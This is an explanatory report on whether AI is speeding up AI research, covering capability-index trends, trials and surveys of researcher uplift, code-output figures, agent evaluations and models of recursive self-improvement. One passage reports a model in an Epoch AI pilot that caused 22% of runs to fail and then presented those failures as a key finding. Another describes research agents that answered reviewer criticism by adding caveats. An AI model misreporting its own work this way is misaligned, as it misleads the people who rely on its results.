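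A commenter pointed out that those outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's own figures, so the same result looked like a large jump compared with Anthropic's earlier models and ordinary compared with models from OpenAI and Google. This would be expected if Anthropic had been behind and was catching up, and Epoch AI's later data support that explanation. Opus 4.5 scored about 4 points below the industry trend at its release, and Opus 4.6 about 2 points below. A company that is catching up can improve faster than the trend for a while without the industry's best models improving any faster.

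Todd considered four explanations. First, the result could be a fluke or a matter of catching up. Second, Anthropic could have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost users about five times as much, so it might be about five times as large. Third, models could be learning general skills of planning and error correction, which would help with increasingly long tasks. Fourth, AI could have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to triple their rate of progress. Todd found the first two most plausible, could not rule out the others, and concluded that it was too early to tell.

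That was the right conclusion, because the explanations differ mainly in what would happen next. Six months of progress in two months is four months ahead of the old trend. If the rate had tripled, the lead would grow to eight months after another two months. After a one-off jump, it would stay at four. If Anthropic had brought forward a later training run, the lead would shrink as the old trend caught up. Nobody could tell from Mythos alone which of these explanations was correct.

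Todd named several things to watch over the following three months, including whether the next one or two major releases would also beat the ECI trend. Three months is short by the arithmetic above, but the index now has scores covering more than three months.

### The newest scores

Those scores allow a simple test for a second bend. Nine reasoning models set ECI records between September 2024 and December 2025, and a straight line fitted to their scores rises 13.1 points a year. The table compares that line's predictions with the scores of the four models that set records in the first half of 2026, as listed in Epoch AI's September data.

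| Model | Release date in 2026 | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February | 156.2 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 157.2 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.0 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 160.7 | 162.5 |

The 2026 models scored slightly higher than the line predicted. GPT-5.5 Pro was furthest ahead, by 2.7 points, or about two and a half months of progress. But each prediction falls within the 90% interval for that model's score, and the lead didn't last. No model released by 13 August beat Fable 5's score, and by then the line had reached 163.0. The public scores up to August therefore give no good evidence of a second bend.

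Epoch AI's own line uses all thirteen record-setting models and rises 14 points a year. It puts Fable 5 almost exactly on trend, at 162.5 against 162.0, but that is a weaker check because the line was fitted partly to Fable 5's score.

The trend stayed close to straight even as Claude began writing most of Anthropic's code. If that kind of help had greatly accelerated the whole field, the trend should have started to curve. Perhaps the help has added little to the pace so far, or has made up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. Other companies may have automated less than Anthropic, which would dilute the effect on an index of the industry's best models. The index also doesn't measure what companies have achieved with unreleased models.

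If the trend continued, the best score on 12 November would be about 168, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174. If the rate had doubled on the day Fable 5 came out, the trend would have reached about 174 by then. So even after five months at twice the old rate, a typical record-setting model would only just have reached the top of the range expected without any change.

As of November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top of Epoch AI's index, but Epoch AI had changed the statistical model behind the scores earlier that month. Comparing a score from the new version with a trend from the old one could create a false bend. Even routine updates change the scores. Gemini 3 Pro was about 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the December 2025 data and slightly behind it in the September 2026 data. A fair test would rescore the older models with the new version and then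 refit the trend.

Like the old version, the new one ignores release dates and compute, so it doesn't build a smooth trend into the scores. It also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. However, a test for a bend is still only valid if a 10-point gain means the same at the top of the scale as lower down. Epoch AI says this should hold in theory. If the newest benchmarks stretched the top of the scale, the trend would curve upwards even if the models were improving at the same rate as before.

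## Measuring how much AI helps researchers

Even a clear bend in the trend wouldn't show that AI had caused it. To show that, we first need to measure how much more people who build models achieve by using AI. *Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's useful output. At an uplift of 2, a researcher does in one month what would otherwise have taken two.

We can't observe how much the same researcher would have done over the same period without AI, so every estimate needs a substitute for that baseline. Estimates for late 2025 and early 2026 range from almost no uplift to about 4×, and much of the spread comes from the choice of substitute.

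### Trials with working developers

In METR's first randomised trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

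The slowdown finding is out of date because it concerns tools from the era of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

In February 2026, METR (2026) described a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks. The last column of the table converts the change in time into a speed-up.

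| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84× |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22× |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04× |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so on these numbers alone AI might have made no difference. But METR thinks the tools probably did speed people up, and by more than the table suggests, because the people and tasks that gained most were dropping out of the trial. A growing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI, even for pay. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

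Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, eight take 9 hours and two take 1 hour, so the total drops from 100 hours to 74. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of 10% instead of 26%. As the tools improve, developers are likely to hold back more tasks, so a series of such trials could show a constant uplift while the true uplift rose.

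Timing tasks has also become harder, because a developer who sets an agent to work on one task and turns to another while waiting can't easily say how long either took. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

METR has considered other designs. It could set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from choosing them but might make them less like real work. It could assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, but then even more people would refuse, and METR would need more developers to detect the same effect. Shorter trials with better pay might persuade more people to comply.

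Of these methods, only a trial can properly establish that AI *caused* a change in working time. But its result applies only to the people and tasks that stay in the trial, and METR's participants were maintaining open-source software. Nobody has published a comparable trial of researchers inside a frontier company.

### Asking researchers

Surveys can include people who would never give up their AI tools for a trial. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. In the results, published in May, the median respondent reported working 3× as fast with AI, but when METR asked how much more value they produced, the medians were only 1.4× to 2×, depending on the wording.

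AI can speed up a researcher's work by more than it raises the work's value, because people change what they do when some tasks become faster. Suppose a researcher with AI spends 30 hours of a week on core work that would have taken 45 hours by hand, and 10 hours building dashboards that would have taken 75. All of this would have taken 120 hours by hand, so the researcher truthfully reports a speed-up of 3×. Without AI, however, the researcher would have skipped the dashboards and spent all 40 hours on core work. If the dashboards are worth as much as 5 hours of core work by hand, the week's output is worth 50 such hours instead of 40, an uplift of 1.25×.

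Anthropic gives a real case where the two might differ. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were clearly useful, but they are among the jobs that Anthropic says wouldn't otherwise have been done, so no one would have spent those four years on them.

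METR tried to measure value by asking about it in three ways. For example, it asked respondents how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. Answers to the different questions were moderately correlated, which suggests that people weren't just making up numbers, though their impressions could still be wrong.

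Several findings suggest that the answers are too high. Respondents recalled an uplift of 1.3× for March 2025, but METR's first trial, which was under way then with different people, found a slowdown. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave lower answers than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least 10× on two or more of the value questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both were overstating the gain. Only about 2% of people responded to METR's cold emails, so those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

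The best-known self-report from inside a company gives a higher estimate. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing around 4× as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question was limited to the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded extra work such as dashboards. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may still have counted such work. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings.

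Surveys can also mislead when a company uses them to argue that a model isn't very capable. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a staff survey in arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument and found the survey to be little evidence either way. It objected to the small sample, the framing, and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". The company's published surveys for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, so one answer moves the result by more than five percentage points.

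METR also raised a broader objection, that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Surveys are probably most useful for tracking change. If the same people answer the same question every few months and overestimate by about the same factor each time, a rise in their answers suggests a real increase, even though each answer is too high. METR plans to survey its respondents again for this reason. It also recommends that companies ask managers, who decide whether the tools are worth their cost and may judge a team's output more soberly than its members do.

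### Counting code

Records of output don't depend on anyone's memory. The most quoted figure is Anthropic's 8× rise in merged code per engineer since 2024, though the company thinks this overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that the figure still implies a researcher uplift above 2×, but others at METR disagree.

The argument borrows a standard formula from economics:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

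If researchers produce M times as much code and their other work, such as thinking, reading, and discussing results, stays the same, research output grows by a factor of M^β, where β is the share of their time they spent coding before AI. For example, if they spent half their time coding and code grows eightfold, output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

The formula assumes that code can replace other work to a moderate degree, for instance when a researcher runs a quick test instead of thinking a problem through. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is higher when one thing can more easily replace another. Kwa tried other assumptions and found that they hardly changed the answer.

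| Elasticity | Coding speed-up needed for 8× the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 (the formula above) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

When code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers who can code faster shift their time to that other work. Code output could then have grown 8× only if the tools made coding extremely fast, which would also free a lot of time for everything else. When code is a good replacement, researchers spend more time coding, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same growth. The two effects nearly cancel, partly by luck, because 8× is close to the growth in code output at which they cancel exactly, which is about 7.4× to a first approximation.

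The answer is far more sensitive to β. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median answer among people asked. If researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, the formula would give 1.87×, and at 70% it would give 4.3×. Uplift exceeds 2× only if coding took up more than a third of their time. Anthropic could determine that share, at least approximately, from its own records.

The inference also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before, but AI tends to write longer code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing by a central estimate of 1.83 reduces the growth in Anthropic's code from 8× to 4.4×. Kwa combined this correction with a model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and got an uplift of 1.84× to 2.08×, which is around the threshold. Without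 the correction for length, the model gives 2.33× to 2.66×.

Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the growth. Output per person was 2.5× the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8× and then 8× over the next two quarters. The newer models aren't much wordier than the ones they replaced. But people who no longer have time to read their code may not notice it becoming bloated.

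Low-value code is the more serious worry, for the same reason as the dashboards. Kwa's examples from METR include building a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Some people may also write more code just because it has become fun. However, the estimate could also be too low, because the calculation assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI made other work 1.3× as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83× to 3.22×. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5×.

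A count of merged code is good evidence that working habits changed and when they did. It is much weaker evidence of how much research sped up, because other people have to work with the code before it improves a model. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck.

### OpenAI's records

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers more kinds of activity. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

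These figures measure effort and spending, so three agents that spend all day on a bad idea still add three workdays to the total. The number of experiments per researcher is closer to a measure of output. It reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown a great deal. Researchers with more chips would have run more experiments even without help from AI.

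Requests for technical help may be a more informative measure. Researchers were posting fewer of them in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for help, and one team had stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. Extra chips probably didn't cause these changes. They suggest that agents had taken over a real part of the work, although only the part that involves getting things to run.

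OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Use grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share. The agents still needed supervision on long tasks. In more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once.

The company concluded that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" its research, but didn't give a factor. It warned that the overall pace probably wouldn't rise as fast as these statistics, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. For example, if half of a project is coding and half is deciding what to try, and AI makes only the coding 10× faster, the project takes 55% of its original time, and deciding fills 91% of that. The project's speed-up is 1.8×, and it would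 be only 2× even if coding were instant.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 8× increase in code. If every project needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of deciding, researchers who used to split their time equally between the two could at most double their code, even if writing it took no time, because each project would still need as much deciding as before. Kwa takes the much larger increase as proof that the bottleneck isn't that strict and that researchers have found ways to use the extra code. But they could equally have produced a lot of code that contributes little. To find out which happened, a company would have to trace which code led to an improvement in a model.

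In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a more sceptical reading of OpenAI's figures on how often its agents succeed. Using a November update, Naam calculates that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, even after a generous adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Similar data from Google give about nine minutes. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon on METR's test tasks was much longer, at about four hours. Part of the gap is because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster.

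The short horizons are good evidence that benchmark results overstate how well agents handle real research. They are weaker evidence about uplift, since an agent that fails often can still save time if researchers can spot its failures quickly and retry with little effort.

### Giving AI the whole job

If deciding what to try is the bottleneck, it matters whether AI can do that too. Most tests of AI research don't measure this, because they give the agent a score to improve. Agents can do very well on such tests. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, they studied how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. They closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the winning method didn't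 carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Another approach is to submit AI-written papers to a conference. But acceptance is a noisy signal. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced *shadow evaluations* to get around both problems. It took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but weren't yet public, so the answers weren't online. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it usually handles. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days,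 $3,000 of AI use, and money for GPUs. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One reviewer called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that none could.

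The agents had started well, with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas after quick tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. They also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which flagged many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and their own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any of the fifteen rounds.

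The engineering went much better. The agents debugged their rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers, with human help on only one technical fault. This surprised people in the field. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have favoured their own way of answering the question. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software ran into nearly all the same failures, so they weren't specific to one model. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of frontier development depends on this kind of open-ended research. If most of it is improving known scores, agents could speed it up a lot without ever writing an acceptable paper.

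*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports a similar pattern from October 2026, though with AI models as the judges. Two models reviewed five agent-written papers, and both gave fairly high marks for correctness and lower ones for novelty. None of their 20 reviews clearly recommended accepting a paper to the main track of a conference.

Claude's judgement seems to be improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the human's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments where the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude is therefore useful as a second opinion when a researcher is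 going astray, which is a form of uplift, but it is not yet ready to direct the research.

Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded the results against the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees, where 100% means the company could safely hand over the task. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

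The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reported that none of them met the employee standard. A model can therefore lead the index and still fall short of what a research organisation expects from its staff.

These tests can show which jobs a company could hand over completely to AI, which matters for claims about recursive self-improvement. They can't give an uplift factor, because they leave out the person who would normally correct the work. Epoch AI had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. On the other tasks, a draft that meets 65% of the requirements may or may not save time, depending on how long a person takes to find and fix the other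 35%. The scores don't measure that time.

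## From faster researchers to faster progress

If AI makes a company's researchers four times as productive, its models will improve less than four times as fast, because research also depends on compute for experiments. Models also improve because companies spend more training compute on them each year, and that part of progress doesn't speed up when researchers become more productive.

### Labour and experiment compute

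Economists use a *production function* to describe how inputs combine into output. A simple one for AI research is:

rate of software progress ∝ (labour)^a × (experiment compute)^(1−a)

Labour is the work of the company's researchers multiplied by their uplift from AI. The number a, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters. Kwa used the same type of formula, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, for code and other work. If a is 0.5, doubling both labour and compute doubles the rate of progress, but a company that can't get more compute has to quadruple its labour for the same result.

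In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt applied this formula to Anthropic's staff survey. With *a* at about 0.55, a true uplift of 4× would make software progress 2.15× as fast. Greenblatt attributes roughly two thirds of overall progress to software and one third to growing training compute, so overall progress would be about 1.75× as fast. But Greenblatt doubted the 4× figure and guessed that the true uplift was about 1.55×. By the same arithmetic, that would speed up overall progress by a factor of less than 1.2.

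The formula uses a strict definition of uplift, which Greenblatt calls *serial labour acceleration*. A 4× uplift in this sense is as valuable as having everyone at the company think, write, talk and code four times as fast. Hiring four times as many people would be worth much less, because they would have to coordinate and sometimes duplicate each other's work. A company also does not get a 10× uplift just because AI does 90% of the work.

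### Working backwards from a doubling

The same reasoning can work backwards, from the overall pace of progress to researchers' productivity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so we can ask how much more productive its researchers would have to be to cause that.

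Suppose training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so that software has to supply all of the extra progress. Let s be the share of growth in effective compute that software normally supplies, measured on a logarithmic scale. If software progress runs x times as fast, overall progress runs s·x + (1−s) times as fast. Setting this equal to 2 gives:

x = 1 + 1/s

To double the overall pace when s is one half, software progress has to become three times as fast, as in Anthropic's own example. If compute grows 5× a year and software 3×, s is about 0.41 and software progress has to become about 3.5 times as fast. The arithmetic can be checked directly. Effective compute grows 15× a year at the normal pace, so at double the pace it grows 15², or 225×. Compute still supplies 5× of that, so software has to supply 45×, which is about 3 to the power 3.5.

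If experiment compute stays on its usual path, a threefold speed-up in software progress with a = 0.5 requires 3², or 9, times the labour. The table gives the required labour uplift for other values of s and a, including a = 0.3 and a = 0.7, which Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible.

| Software's share of progress (s) | Required software speed-up | Uplift if a = 0.7 | Uplift if a = 0.5 | Uplift if a = 0.3 |
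|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2.5× | 3.7× | 6.3× | 21× |
| 1/2 | 3× | 4.8× | 9× | 39× |
| 0.41 | 3.5× | 5.9× | 12× | 63× |

Published estimates fall within this range. Greenblatt's preferred values give 5.3×, and he believes a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would give about 8×. Anthropic said in the spring that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing. If it was observing 4×, the uplift needed would be 40×, which Greenblatt finds far too high. The table reaches 39× only if labour matters much less than compute.

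Cotra used this kind of calculation to infer how productive Anthropic's researchers had become. Cotra estimated that doubling overall progress requires software progress to be 2.5–3 times as fast, then widened the range to 2–3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain. Squaring those numbers gives a labour uplift of 4–9×. Cotra raised this to about 10× because Anthropic had already been moving faster for several months and had used up some of the easier ideas. This would be like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, which Cotra doubts any amount of hiring could match.

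Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12×, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The match is only modest support, because self-reports tend to overstate uplift and reasonable values of a and s can give anything from 4× to 63×.

The inference also assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than usual. If it had risen to three times its usual level, tripling software progress would take a labour uplift of only 3×, not 9×. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses Greenblatt's formula to make a similar argument that AI caused less than half of the speed-up.

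### Can a shortage of compute cap the gain?

In the Cobb–Douglas formula, enough labour can always make up for a lack of compute. Many people doubt this, since even a brilliant researcher learns little without running experiments. A more general production function, known as CES (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), allows for a hard limit:

rate of software progress ∝ [a × (labour)^ρ + (1−a) × (experiment compute)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

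The elasticity of substitution, which Kwa varied for code and other work, is 1/(1−ρ). As it approaches 1, the formula approaches Cobb–Douglas. When it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits how far extra labour can raise progress. For example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and a = 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/compute), with both inputs measured relative to their starting levels. If compute stays at 1, the result approaches 2 as labour grows but never exceeds it.

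| Elasticity of substitution | Software speed-up from 9× labour | Labour needed for a 3× speed-up | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3× | 9× | None |
| 0.8 | 2.6× | 14× | 16× |
| 0.67 | 2.25× | 42× | 4× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | Impossible | 2× |

The elasticity makes little difference until uplifts are large. At 0.5, no amount of AI help could triple software progress unless experiment compute also grew faster.

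Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of staff and compute varied with the relative price of the two. They found that labour and compute replace each other easily in one version of their analysis and hardly at all in the other.

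The versions differ in how they count compute. The first uses the total amount, and the second uses the number of experiments a company could run with that amount at close to the size of the largest current models. By the second count, a company can buy many more chips every year and still have less compute. Suppose its experiment compute grows 3.3× a year, in line with the world's stock of AI chips, while the largest training runs grow 4.5×. The number of full-sized experiments it can run then falls by about a quarter each year.

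Much of the dispute therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be. Gundlach's finding that the biggest past gains depended on scale suggests small tests can miss the most important ideas. Companies also seem to find experiments well worth paying for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

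On the other side, researchers already try most ideas on small models first. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and AI could help researchers choose experiments more carefully or stop unpromising ones early. Past gains may also have depended on scale partly because companies expected to have more compute every year and looked for methods that would use it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers with a fixed supply of compute might look for methods that work well in small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

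A hard limit is also difficult to reconcile with the past if total compute is what matters. Compute has grown faster than staff at these companies, so if compute was the scarce input several years ago, labour should be the scarce input today, and AI labour would now help a great deal. Anyone arguing for such a limit therefore has to use the second way of counting, in which the required size of experiments keeps rising.

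Neither side has strong evidence. Ho and Whitfill wrote in 2025 that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. METR found no sign that experiment compute would significantly hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months. But it added, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that it wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times.

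### Why a constant uplift fades

Even a large uplift won't keep progress fast for long unless the uplift keeps growing. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, companies have needed ever more research effort to keep technology improving at a steady rate.

Research effort at AI companies has been growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes in its rough calibration that this effort, meaning labour and experiment compute combined, has tripled each year. That growth produced a steady rate of software progress rather than an accelerating one.

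Suppose a company with this history suddenly gets an uplift that triples its research effort, and the uplift then stays constant. Staff and compute keep growing as before. If the rate of progress is proportional to effort but falls as ideas get harder, the following happens:

| Time since the uplift | Rate of software progress, compared with the old rate | Lead over the old path |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3× | None |
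| 6 months | 1.6× | 7 months |
| 1 year | 1.3× | 9 months |
| 2 years | 1.1× | 11 months |

The lead approaches but doesn't exceed one year, because the company would have had triple the effort a year later anyway. Progress is faster for a year or two, then returns to its old rate.

To keep software progress at three times its old rate, the labour uplift has to grow quickly. After six months at that rate, the company has made 18 months of progress and is a year ahead of schedule. The remaining ideas are as hard as those it would normally have faced a year later, when it would have had three times the effort available. It therefore needs three times as much effort again. If a = 0.5 and compute is still on its usual path, the labour uplift has to rise from 9× to 81×.

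Sustaining a doubled rate is much easier. After six months the company is only half a year ahead, and the required labour uplift rises from 4× to about 12×. Cotra's estimate of roughly 10× is close to this, so it fits the lower end of the assumed range for software progress. If software progress at Anthropic really tripled for half a year, AI help with labour probably doesn't fully explain it. The company probably also had more experiment compute than usual, or found a run of unusually easy improvements.

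### When progress feeds on itself

In reality the uplift does grow, because researchers keep getting better models. The question is whether it grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of new ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for the case in which progress would keep speeding up even if the company stopped adding staff and compute. This requires:

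return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. When growth is steady, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. The paper takes both to be 3× a year, so the return is 1. For the third factor, the paper uses the relationship between training compute and the ECI, in which a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points.

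With these numbers, the condition holds if a model that scores one point higher on the ECI raises research effort by at least 15%. A 15% rise in effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 15%, which is worth about one more ECI point, so each point of progress leads to another. Each round of progress is larger than the one before if effort rises by more than 15%, and smaller if it rises by less.

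The paper's rough estimate of the actual effect is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain. If uplift went from nothing to the 4× in Anthropic's survey over those 16 points, it grew about 9% with each point. The 4× is probably too high. Labour is also only part of research effort, so with a = 0.5, a 4× labour uplift just doubles effort, or raises it about 4% per point.

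The loop isn't self-sustaining on these figures, but uplift may have grown faster recently than the average shows. Suppose uplift reached 2× over the first 12 points and went from 2× to 4× over the last four. The latest models would then be adding about 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold could also be wrong. If Anson Ho is right that algorithmic progress is about 10× a year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to roughly 7%. But if research effort has been growing much faster than 3× a year, the return is lower and the threshold higher. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a July note published by METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

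Weaker feedback can still raise the pace permanently. At 9%, each ECI point eventually leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to 0.35 of another, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points. A company that kept adding staff and compute at its old rate would therefore eventually settle at about 2.4 times its old pace of overall progress. At 4%, the figure would be about 1.4 times. So feedback could permanently double the pace only if it were nearly as strong as the survey suggests.

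Forethought looks further ahead, to AI systems that can do all of the research. It estimates that deploying them would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Doubling software efficiency lets a company run about twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If those researchers can then more than double efficiency again, progress keeps accelerating. Forethought's researchers think this is likely, because software seems to have improved faster than research effort has grown.

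That comparison depends heavily on the uncertain estimates of algorithmic progress. If efficiency and effort both grow 3× a year, the return is 1, the threshold between acceleration and slowdown. If efficiency grows 10× a year while effort still grows 3×, the return is 2.1. But doubling the number of AI researchers doesn't double the compute for their experiments. If a = 0.5, that halves the effective return to 1.05, barely above the threshold.

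Even perfectly measured past growth rates may not settle the question. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a company can use only so many researchers at once. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test some changes before they can start on others. AI research is similarly sequential, since an experiment takes time to run and the next one often depends on its result.

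Better tools can raise this limit. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents, for instance, lets a project use more of them productively. If such tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual result still holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if they improve too slowly, growth becomes faster but doesn't keep accelerating. The limit may rarely have mattered in the past, when researchers were scarce, so we would learn little about it from historical data. Trammell adds that AI could also speed up research without running more copies, for example by developing better judgement.

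### One-time jumps

Most of these models treat research progress as a single quantity, so it doesn't matter whether the improvements found so far were easy or deep. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argue that it does matter. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while an AI agent can reach only the lower branches but picks them more cheaply. Their formula is:

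apples remaining = λ × e^(−H−G) + (1−λ) × e^(−H)

λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, and H and G measure how much searching people and agents have done. Both terms shrink as people work. The second doesn't contain G, so agents can't reduce it however long they search.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 40 of them within the agent's reach, and people pick 10% of the remaining apples each month. Without the agent, the number left goes from 100 to 90 and then 81. If the agent first picks the 40 it can reach, the number goes from 60 to 54 and then about 49. People still pick at the same 10% rate, but the agent has saved them nearly five months of work. Running the same agent again adds nothing, while a new model that reaches higher brings another jump.

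A series of such jumps can still look like a lasting change of rate. If a new model arrives every four months and each jump is worth five months of human work, the company makes nine months of progress every four months, or 2.25 times its old pace. That pace lasts only while new models keep arriving and each one improves enough on the last. If the company kept using the same model, progress would fall back to the human rate.

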